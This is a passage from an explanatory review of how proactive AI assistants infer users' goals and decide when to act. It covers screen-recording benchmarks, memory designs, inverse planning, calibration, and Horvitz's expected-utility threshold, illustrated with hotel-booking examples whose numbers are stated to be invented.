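These labels come from what users did, which is an advantage over the three outside annotators in Lu and colleagues' study. But someone who struggled with a spreadsheet for 20 minutes and never asked an assistant still counts as having no need. The categories are also broader than goals, since "information lookup" covers looking up both a train time and a symptom. The researchers filtered out banking and medical applications, and volunteers could delete any screenshot. This was right for privacy, but it probably removed some of the situations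 where a user's purpose is hardest to guess.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. All six are older than today's leading models, as is GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the WAGIBench results. The comparisons between set-ups are therefore more useful than the scores.

Without long-term memory, the models chose the right category about 28 to 38% of the time. Information lookup accounts for 35% of the requests in the dataset, so a program that always chose that category would do about as well if the test cases have a similar mix. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best accuracy on timing, at 64.4%. GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the needs because it predicted a need almost everywhere, and only 53% of its interventions were right. Its F1 score was 68%, while an agent that always intervened would have scored about 67%, since about half of the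 test moments were moments of need.

The researchers then varied the window of history from 10 seconds to 10 minutes. Predictions of both timing and category improved as the window grew, but category accuracy gained little after five minutes. Most of the screenshots related to a request came shortly before it, and a few came earlier. Older events may still matter. If the finance office had promised the charity worker the figures the day before, even a ten-minute window would not have included the promise.

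Adding the screenshot itself, rather than only the text on it, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the category from 28.4% to 34.0% but lowered its accuracy on timing from 54.9% to 52.5%. Qwen3-VL-Plus showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain on the category.

### Real and synthetic training data

Tang and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on 741 examples, either from the real recordings or from a language model's simulations.

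| Model | Training examples | Accuracy on timing | Accuracy on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.3% | 32.3% |
| | Synthetic | 62.1% | 34.8% |
| | Real | 74.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 51.7% | 35.3% |
| | Synthetic | 54.8% | 36.2% |
| | Real | 63.5% | 41.8% |

Real examples helped far more. Synthetic data gets the timing of requests wrong, for example. The researchers measured this timing with a burstiness score, B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the mean gap between uses of an assistant and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Perfectly regular use gives −1, use at random moments gives about 0, and clusters of requests separated by long breaks give values closer to 1. The volunteers' requests scored 0.787. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to ask for help, the score was 0.166. People who ask an assistant one question often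 ask several more within minutes, and an agent trained on simulated users has fewer chances to learn this.

### Long-term memory

Tang and colleagues compared three ways to give a model information from further back. The best was a memory graph, which raised average accuracy on the category from 0.312 to 0.396 and accuracy on timing from 0.537 to 0.601. The graph stores counts of how often people asked for help in each application, the kinds of help they asked for, and the words in the window title. The agent's prompt then includes a line such as "Code Programming 45%, Knowledge Q&A 30%" for the application on screen.

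Searching for similar past events raised category accuracy only to 33.2%, but it brought the model's guess at the user's question closer to the real wording than the graph did. A third method, which summarised each user's habits as short personas, made category predictions less accurate for all three models with a published breakdown. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 28.4% to 24.0%.

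The graph succeeds by giving the agent base rates for what people usually want in a given application, which helps when the situation is typical. An agent relying on these rates would misjudge the person who bought heavy metal tickets for a brother. It would also make the same prediction for all three versions of the charity worker, because they have the same document open in the same program.

Some needs can only be met long after they arise. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery shop. Its test scenarios each contain 200 everyday events, with an average of about 115 between when a need arises and when the agent has to decide. Each scenario has four versions: the user has a need and a chance to act on it, a need but no chance to act, a need that something else has already settled, or no need. An agent that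 reacts to every grocery shop would fail the last two, in which the user passes the shop but needs no reminder.

GPT-5.4, which received the whole history, gave the right help for 77% of the needs but had a false detection rate of 24%. Its input included the relevant event among nearly 200 others. Searching the history for events that resembled the present moment also worked badly, because related events can look as different as a shop front and an empty carton. The best ordinary search found the right earlier event only 21% of the time.

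Whenever the researchers' own system stores an event, it notes the future situations in which the event might matter. It also links the event to anything later that resolves it, so that it does not recommend buying milk the user has already bought. The system found the right earlier event 81% of the time. With a much smaller model than GPT-5.4 and only ten past events as input, it gave the right help for 67% of the needs, with a false detection rate of 4.3%. Without the links, that rate rose to 14.7%. Part of the system's lead over GPT-5.4 may come from training, since the researchers trained the small model on other scenarios from the same benchmark. However, it did nearly as well on types of situation excluded from its training.

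*MemU-Bench* (2026) also found that the form of the memory matters. It tested agents that operate apps on vague instructions, and they failed without the user's history. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, succeeded in 35.6% of tasks with a running summary of the user's past behaviour and in 52.5% with a structured memory.

### Reasoning aloud

A builder can also have the model write out its reasoning before it decides. Tang and colleagues describe a case in which this caused a false alarm. A user had several tabs open in Microsoft Edge, one of them related to Google's Gemini, and needed no help. When the model answered directly, it correctly predicted no need. When it reasoned aloud, it went through these steps:

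1. It noted that the user was in Edge with several tabs open and had been active there for the past five minutes. This was accurate.
2. It suggested that the user might be doing research or studying, and added that it could not determine the exact activity, because it had no text from the pages.
3. It reasoned that someone with several pages open may suffer from "information overload", may need to find something quickly or may want to compare pages. It concluded that the user might need assistance.
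4. It classified the need as an information query.

The model concluded that the user needed help. The cues were all correct, so the error was a misreading of them. It came in the third step, when the model took "several pages open" as a sign of difficulty, though nothing on the screen supported this. The model had already written that it did not know what the user was doing, but this did not change its conclusion.

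The prompt also contributed to the errors. It instructed the model to describe the activity, then analyse "potential problems or needs the user may encounter", and only then judge whether help was needed, but almost any activity has potential problems. A builder could instead instruct the model to look for evidence of a present difficulty, such as a repeated search or an error message, and to predict no need if it finds none.

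The effect of this kind of prompt varied widely. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a direct answer and the second for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on timing | Share of needs caught | Accuracy on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% → 55.7% | 96.2% → 99.5% | 28.4% → 30.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% → 59.8% | 93.4% → 72.5% | 36.3% → 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% → 61.1% | 81.1% → 86.6% | 36.5% → 35.0% |
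| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% → 53.5% | 97.0% → 61.3% | 37.1% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 50.8% | 85.7% → 99.0% | 32.3% → 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% → 41.0% | 94.4% → 17.1% | 35.3% → 34.1% |

When they reasoned aloud, Llama-3.1-8B began to intervene in almost every situation and Qwen3-VL-8B almost stopped intervening. The browser-tabs error is therefore only one way reasoning can go wrong, and a builder would have to test the effect on the particular model. Reasoning also takes time. Qwen3-VL-Plus took about 22 seconds per answer, while most models that answered directly took less than five.

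Reasoning did help in *ProAgent*, where training the model to first describe the scene raised its timing accuracy by 3.6%. The description covers what the camera shows, such as a user looking at headphones in a shop, and the model had learned from examples which descriptions go with a need.

### Missing information or weak use of it

Agents may misread users because the data lacks the deciding fact, or because the model makes poor use of facts that would be enough for a person. More sensors help only in the first case, and better models, training and memory help only in the second.

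There is good evidence that models make poor use of the data they already have. On WAGIBench, people beat the best model from the same short clips. When a participant in one clip looked at a pile of laundry and checked a coin purse, every human rater inferred that the participant wanted to find a laundromat, but only half of the models did. In the delayed-needs test, GPT-5.4 had the whole history and still raised many false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on timing rose by almost 17 percentage points after training on real examples with no new type of input, so the data must have contained signals that the model had not been using. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact persona behind the labels, but F1 still reached only 0.27 to 0.39.

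But these comparisons mostly use scenes or labels constructed so that the answer could be found. An outsider can infer the laundromat because the script's author included a coin purse to point to it, but real users don't plant such clues. In Tang and colleagues' recordings of real work, even the trained models chose the right category only about 42% of the time, and nobody has measured how well a person would do with the same five minutes of screenshots. Kola and colleagues' study of diary clashes suggests that the cues lack some of the needed information, since ratings that a model estimated from them brought none of the improvement that users' own ratings did.

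The available results suggest that agents' poor use of the data they already have explains much of the gap on scripted tests. They also suggest, with less certainty, that missing information matters more in ordinary life. A builder can check which problem a particular agent has by giving a few people the same data the agent received and asking them to write down the user's goal, without a list to choose from. If they get it right and the agent doesn't, adding another sensor is probably not the best way to improve the agent. If they also get it wrong, or disagree with each other, the agent probably needs information that its data doesn't contain.

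### Facts that sensors seldom hold

The wearer's purpose is the most obvious of these facts. In one WAGIBench clip, the wearer sees a flower and might want to look it up or send someone a picture of it. Either way, the wearer starts by looking at the flower, so a sharper camera would help identify the species but not the purpose.

The data also often leaves out who owns what. Suppose the empty oat-milk carton is in a fridge that the user shares with two flatmates. The camera on the user's glasses records the carton correctly, but if the milk belongs to a flatmate, a reminder outside the grocery shop would be a false alarm. Similarly, any of the three might be responsible for an overdue bill on the kitchen table. A name on an envelope or an account would help, but households often don't label things everyone there already knows about.

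Computers record one kind of permission, the access rights to a file. These show that the user can forward a colleague's draft, but not whether the colleague, who shared it for comments, would mind if the funder received it. An agent that treats access as permission could send the draft without breaking any rule in the system.

Agreements made in conversation may leave no record. If the user and a colleague agree in the corridor that the colleague will answer John, the user's inbox still shows John's email as unanswered and the calendar still shows a free slot on Thursday, so the agent drafts an acceptance. If the user sends it without thinking, John gets two replies, which may offer different times. A microphone could have recorded the conversation, but the colleague may not have agreed to be recorded.

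## Working out the likely goal from behaviour

When an agent's data lacks the fact that would settle the user's goal, the agent can still estimate which goals are more likely. It lists the goals the user might have and compares how well each one explains what the user has done. Researchers have studied this task since the 1980s under the names plan recognition and goal recognition. In 1986, Kautz and Allen used logic to determine whether the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for a goal. Logic alone cannot rank two goals that fit the actions equally well, and by 1991 Charniak and Goldman had developed a version that used probabilities.

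### Planning in reverse

A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by running this process backwards. An observer sees the actions, assumes that the person is acting sensibly towards some goal, and asks which goal would have led to those actions. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

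P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of the actions if the person has that goal. The observer multiplies the two to get a score for each goal, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get the posterior, P(goal | actions).

The likelihood has to allow for mistakes and detours, since even someone with a clear goal does not always take the best next step. Baker and colleagues used a formula that later researchers call noisy rationality:

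P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in situation s for someone with goal g, and the sum runs over every available action a′. In a maze, the value is higher when the action leaves a shorter path to the goal. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If one of two actions has a value one unit higher, a person chooses it 88% of the time with β = 2, 62% of the time with β = 0.5, and at random with β = 0. When β is high, a single detour on the way to a goal is strong evidence against that goal.

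The planner generates the actions expected for each goal, even in a maze nobody has walked through, so an observer using this formula doesn't need records of what people with each goal have done before.

### Comparing the method with human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested the method in three experiments, with 16, 16 and 23 participants. Participants watched a dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway along the path, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places, A, B and C.

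In one maze, a solid wall stood between the alien and both A and B. The shortest route to either went around the top of the wall, so participants rated A and B about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall and taken a step towards one of them. In another maze, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the alien went around this wall instead of through the gap, participants immediately rated B less likely. They drew different conclusions from the same movement because the mazes had different routes open.

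In the second experiment, participants saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw an alien take one or more paths and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table shows how closely four models matched people's judgements, as correlations (1 is a perfect match).

| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
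|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal nearest the direction of the last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model that best matched people was always an inverse-planning model, but not always the same one. A designer therefore has to decide whether users' goals can change or include intermediate stops, and a wrong choice can make the model a poor match.

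The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment. It failed on a few trials where the latest moves fitted both goals A and B but the earlier path favoured one of them. An agent that looks only at the user's last action could likewise pass most tests but fail when the history matters, as the photocopier's help system did.

These correlations measure agreement with human guesses, so a high correlation does not show that the guesses were right. Participants in the first two experiments also chose among goals marked on the screen, which made the task easier, just as the multiple-choice format did in WAGIBench.

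### Four reasons to have hotel pages open

Suppose a user has several hotel pages open. The agent considers four goals: booking the user's own trip, collecting options for a colleague, filling in an expense claim, and idle reading. It then sees the user switch between tabs. The probabilities below are invented.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of a switch | Prior × likelihood | After one switch | After five switches |
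|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trip | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Options for a colleague | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Expense claim | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| Idle reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |

The products add to 0.49, and dividing each one by 0.49 gives the posteriors after one switch. If further switches are independent and have the same likelihoods, the first two posteriors level off at 0.71 and 0.29. Someone comparing hotels switches tabs as often for a colleague's trip as for their own, so the user's own trip remains 2.5 times as likely as the colleague's, as in the priors. All the added confidence comes from ruling out the expense claim and the idle reading.

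An agent that acts once a goal's probability passes 0.7 would act after the fourth switch. It might enter the user's name and card details on a booking form, even though it had learned nothing about whose trip it was.

Suppose that after the first switch the agent finds an email in which the colleague asks for hotel options. The likelihood of this email is 0.8 if the user is collecting options for the colleague and 0.05 under each of the other goals. The posterior for the colleague's options rises from 0.24 to 0.84, and the posterior for the user's own trip falls to 0.13. If the agent had found the email after five switches, the posterior for the colleague's options would have been 0.86, so the extra switches would not have kept the agent on the wrong goal.

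Repeated cues of one kind can make an agent more confident without helping it tell the two leading goals apart. A builder can check for this by comparing how likely the cue is under each goal. If the likelihoods are about equal, the agent should look for a different kind of cue, such as a request in the inbox or a clash between the hotel dates and the user's calendar.

Real tab switches are not independent either. Someone deciding between two hotels may go back and forth ten times in a minute, and an agent that counts each switch as separate evidence will become too confident. As with John's invitation, the list may also leave out what the user wants, such as cancelling a booking.

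### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft researchers began building an agent of this kind for office software in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that monitored people's use of the Excel spreadsheet and estimated what help they needed. The researchers modelled the user's goals and needs separately.

In studies run before the prototype was built, human experts secretly played the part of the help system. People with different levels of skill worked through spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room, who did not know the tasks, watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Sometimes the answer came to them suddenly after a period of confusion.

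Bad advice misled both users and experts. Users had been told that the system was experimental, but they still took its advice seriously and often tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this on their screens, took it as a sign that they had guessed the goal correctly, and sent more advice like it. But the users' behaviour was weak evidence of their goals because the advice had prompted it, much as an "Accept" button can prompt an acceptance. Over time the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

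The studies also showed which cues to look for, including searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, closing a dialog box soon after opening it, and pausing after a burst of activity. The researchers linked these cues to goals and needs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each link carries probabilities. Experts supplied the probabilities. A pause, for example, is more likely both when the user wants help and when something unrelated has distracted them. A search through the menus makes it more plausible that they want help. Older cues counted for less, and the experts set a half-life for some cues, measured in user actions.

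The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. It offered help when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust. The researchers also tried setting the threshold by weighing benefits against drawbacks. If the user ignored the offer, the window showed a brief apology and closed, and the prototype did not repeat the offer until its list of likely topics changed.

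In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which used parts of this research but differed from the prototype in several ways.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals per application, in less depth |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | A profile kept between sessions | No profile |
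| Typed questions | Analysed together with actions | Analysed without recent actions or context |
| Inferred help | Offered unprompted above a threshold | Available only when the user asked for help |

The Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip, is a poor test of Lumière's main idea because Microsoft left out the part that judged whether the user wanted help. The 1998 paper on Lumière gives no accuracy figures for the full prototype.

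### When the user may not be acting sensibly

All these likelihoods depend on an assumption about how sensibly people pursue their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

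Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. To prove this, choose a planner that produces the behaviour π whatever the person wants. Longer observation would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation.

One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. On that measure, three useless explanations are among the simplest:

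- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

A program can produce each of these from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. A realistic account would be longer because it would have to include details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The researchers argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the result also depends on measuring program length in a "reasonable" programming language.

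Even a sensible explanation of a user's behaviour has an opposite that is about as simple and fits the behaviour equally well. In the noisy-rationality formula, changing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability the same. For example, a user who closes the page of every expensive hotel may want a cheap room and be choosing well, but someone who wants an expensive room and reliably acts against that goal would make the same clicks.

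No builder would take the second reading seriously, but a milder form of the problem is common. Suppose a user sets a reminder to exercise at seven every morning and dismisses it every day for a month. The user may have lost interest and be glad to have the reminder deleted. Or they may still want to exercise but find it too hard at that hour, and an evening reminder would be more useful. Noisy rationality handles this badly because it treats mistakes as random, so 30 dismissals in a row look like a preference for staying in bed.

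Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Setting β above zero is one such assumption, and it is enough to rule out the mirror image.

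Another assumption is that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. Under this assumption, the agent can ask whether the user still wants to exercise and learn more from the answer than from another month of dismissals. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. An imperfect answer is still useful if it is more likely under one goal than the other, whereas the dismissals may be equally likely under both.

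### Using language models to propose and compare goals

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises traditional goal inference methods for assuming that the designer already knows the possible goals, how actions relate to them, and how the person chooses actions. Many of these methods also give every goal the same prior probability, which ignores the person's habits. A robot with equal priors cannot predict from the time alone that its owner will want coffee at eight in the morning.

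A language model can fill part of this gap. Given the hotel pages, it could suggest cancelling a booking even if nobody had listed that goal. But when it names only the most likely goal, its answer combines the prior (how common the goal is) with how well the goal fits the cues, so a builder cannot inspect or correct either one separately. The model may also infer a need that doesn't exist, as one did from a few open browser tabs.

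*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models change their answers as evidence builds up. It used standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by lorry. Each model received a list of candidate goals, about 14 on average, and between 10% and 100% of the actions in someone's plan. It had to give each goal a score, and the scores had to add up to 1. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it.

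The researchers compared the models with a traditional method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. For each goal, this method calculates the share of its landmarks that have already occurred.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
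| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, so it seems to have relied on general expectations about such problems and made little use of the actions. GPT-OSS became more accurate as it saw more of the plan. Its lead at 10% is partly due to the scoring, since it tied nearly five goals as most likely on average, while the landmark method tied 1.3. GPT-5.4 became less accurate between 10% and 30%, when it narrowed its top choices from 4.6 to 2.0 on average and often dropped the right one. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer.

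The models had to give their scores before explaining them, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reasoning first would have helped. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case, it described a block as relevant in its explanation but didn't account for that block in its scores. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation to show why it chose a goal.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from a conversation, but do much better when they can reason step by step and run code. In one test, the researchers set the prior and the probability of each measurement for fictional proteins, so there was a correct posterior. Modern reasoning models could calculate such posteriors exactly and remained consistent over more than ten observations.

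An agent that has the hotel numbers can do the arithmetic, but getting numbers such as 0.6 and 0.05 is harder because nobody supplies them for a real user. The list of possible goals may also change. For a guessing game that could involve any animal, Filbry and colleagues had the models keep a shortlist and add or remove candidates in each round. They describe this as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, which assumes a fixed list. In the hotel case, an agent that thinks of "cancel a booking" only after five switches has to give it a prior and then work out how likely all five switches would have been if that were the goal.

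### Combining language models with inverse planning

Several recent systems use a language model to supply possible goals or likelihoods, then combine them using Bayes' rule or an approximation of it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helps a person build something without knowing exactly what the person's goal is. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, then compares these predictions with what the person did. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model also proposes the goals.

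*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes another method, GOOD, which infers goals from conversation. It keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language. After each turn, a language model simulates the user as if they had each goal, to estimate how likely their words would have been. GOOD then updates the goals' probabilities, adds new goals and removes unlikely ones.

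*AutoToM* (2025), which automates inverse planning with a language model, reports that the model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and that its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. The second problem would affect the hotel case, where the two leading goals produce almost the same behaviour. Suppose the model estimated the likelihood of a tab switch as 0.6 for the user's own trip and 0.55 for the colleague's, when both should be 0.6. After 20 switches, this error alone would raise the estimated probability of the user's own trip to about 93%.

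These methods are also slow, since they call the language model many times. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead trained small models to produce several goals with probabilities in a single step. The training needed no labels for people's true goals. The model earned a reward, calculated as follows:

R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. A planner or another language model estimates the likelihood, and the prior is either uniform or also estimated by a language model. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the Bayesian posteriors. With the hotel numbers after one switch, putting all the probability on the user's own trip would give a reward of log 0.30, or −1.20, while giving the correct posteriors would give log 0.49, or −0.71. The last term rewards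 the model for spreading its probabilities. Without it, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the most likely goal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models as helpers in two simulated settings and measured how much faster the person being helped finished. In a grid world where the task was to bring two coloured blocks together, MindZero achieved a speedup of 23% to 25%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none. These two larger models changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block. In simulated flats, the best MindZero model achieved a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 9.4% for GPT-5.2. The larger models ran without extended reasoning because the helper had to respond in real time.

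The researchers also removed parts of the method in the household test. When the model could give only one goal, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. Without the term that rewards spreading probability across goals, it fell to 5.2%. Much of the benefit therefore came from considering several goals at once. Removing the prior had a smaller effect, reducing the speedup to 17.0%, but the prior also prevented a model from getting a high likelihood by predicting that the person wanted every object in the flat.

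In a further test, 12 people carried out household tasks in the simulation. MindZero gave a speedup of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, but 12 people are too few to show that the two are equally good. The test also favoured a prior based on typical behaviour, because the researchers assigned the tasks and all of them were ordinary household goals.

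### Checking the agent's confidence

An agent can use its probabilities to decide when to act only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the goals it rates at 70% turn out to be right. Recent studies differ on whether agents are overconfident or underconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents consistently reported confidence higher than their success rate. It suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify the choice instead of criticising it. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking cases from more to less certain.

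In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), by contrast, a system's confidence scores tended to be too low when they were inaccurate. The system draws conclusions about people from their computer activity, such as that someone who reads emails about airline bonuses is probably a frequent traveller. Its confidence scores had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, of 0.17, where zero is perfect and always giving 50% would score 0.25. However, these conclusions were mostly about a person's traits and habits, and an agent may be well calibrated on those but not on what the user wants at the moment.

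Builders can correct an agent's poor calibration without improving its ability to infer goals. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) studied a vision-language model that infers what a person wants while the person and a robot share control. The model was right 79% of the time but was underconfident, with an average gap of 39.7 percentage points between its confidence and accuracy. Adjusting its confidence scores cut the gap to 7.6 points without changing its accuracy.

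The researchers then combined the model's estimates over time with Bayes' rule. The share of wrong switches between goals fell from 3.8% to 1.1%, so the robot behaved more steadily. But the model became overconfident. The gap grew to 17.3 points, while accuracy stayed at 79%. Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so treating them as independent evidence may have inflated the confidence, as counting every tab switch would in the hotel example. Builders who combine estimates this way should then recheck calibration on cases where users have said what they were trying to do.

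## Choosing between silence, a question, preparation and action

Even when an agent's probability for a user's goal is well calibrated, the right action also depends on how much the user gains if the agent is right and loses if it is wrong. An agent that is 61% sure a user is booking a hotel for their own trip could reasonably put together a shortlist, but it should not pay for a room. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for weighing these gains and losses against the probability, and papers on proactive agents still build on it.

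### When acting is better than waiting

Horvitz considers one goal and one action, which gives four outcomes: the user has the goal or doesn't, and the agent acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- Waiting: p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

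Let B be the gain from acting rightly, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal), and let C be the loss from acting wrongly, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

If a wrong action harms the user as much as a right one helps, the agent should act when p is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so a designer doesn't need to measure them in any particular unit.

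The threshold changes with the user's circumstances. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so C rises and the agent should be surer before it acts. A larger screen lowers C, because a new window covers less of the user's work. If the user is in a hurry, missing help does more harm, so B rises and the threshold falls.

### LookOut

Horvitz used this rule in LookOut, a system that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. Its initial training set was about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut could store that message as another relevant training example.

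At a low probability LookOut did nothing, and at a middling one it asked whether the user wanted help. At a high probability it searched the email for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. Asking is best in the middle of the range because an unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but having to answer a question first makes a wanted action slightly less useful. Users could set the two thresholds separating these responses themselves or enter their own utilities.

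If LookOut couldn't identify an exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that uncertain agents generally do less, but do it correctly. With John's email, LookOut might have opened the calendar at Thursday. That would help equally whether the user wanted to accept the invitation or hoped to find a clash. LookOut wouldn't need to know which, so it could avoid misreading the user's goal.

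Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. They spent more time on longer messages, until the time levelled off. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If a user ignored a question, the on-screen character apologised and disappeared, much as Lumière's window did. Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut was right or how much time it saved.

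### Four options for the hotel pages

In the hotel example, the agent put the probability that the user was booking their own trip at 0.61 after one tab switch. Suppose a correct booking is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −4, because the user has to cancel it and recover the money. A shortlist is worth 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. A question is worth −q, whatever the answer. These values are invented, like the probabilities.

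| Option | Gain if right (B) | Loss if wrong (C) | Value at p = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare a shortlist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Ask, then book if the user confirms | 1 − q | q | 0.61 − q |
| Book at once | 1 | 4 | −0.95 |

Booking at once requires at least a 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, probability that the guess is right. More tab switches would raise the probability to 0.71 at most. The shortlist requires only 0.5, and its expected value is 0.61 × 0.5 − 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.11. Asking first gives the user the full value of a booking if the guess is right and avoids the wrong booking if it isn't. It is better than the shortlist when q is below 0.50. If the user is giving a presentation and q is 0.55, the agent should prepare the shortlist quietly and ask later.

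The option of asking also raises the probability needed to justify booking without permission. When silence was the only alternative, booking needed a probability above 0.8. If q is 0.2, it needs one above 0.95, and asking is better than both silence and booking between 0.2 and 0.95.

The shortlist may be worth more than 0.11, because it could also help a user who is collecting options for a colleague. The user has one of these two goals with a probability of about 0.85. If the shortlist serves both equally well, its value is 0.35, and asking is better only if q is below 0.26. An agent that cannot tell two goals apart can look for a step that helps with both, as LookOut did when it opened the calendar.

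The estimates may also be too high, because 0.61 is only the probability that the user has the goal, whereas LookOut's classifier estimated whether the user wanted the service. If one in five people booking their own trip would rather do it without help, the probability that help is welcome falls to 0.49, and a shortlist that serves only this goal has a slightly negative expected value.

The answer depends heavily on C. If the hotel offers free cancellation and C falls to 0.5, the booking threshold drops to 0.33, and an agent with 0.61 confidence should book rather than stay silent. If a builder sets C too low, the agent will act too readily even if it infers goals perfectly.

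### What an interruption costs

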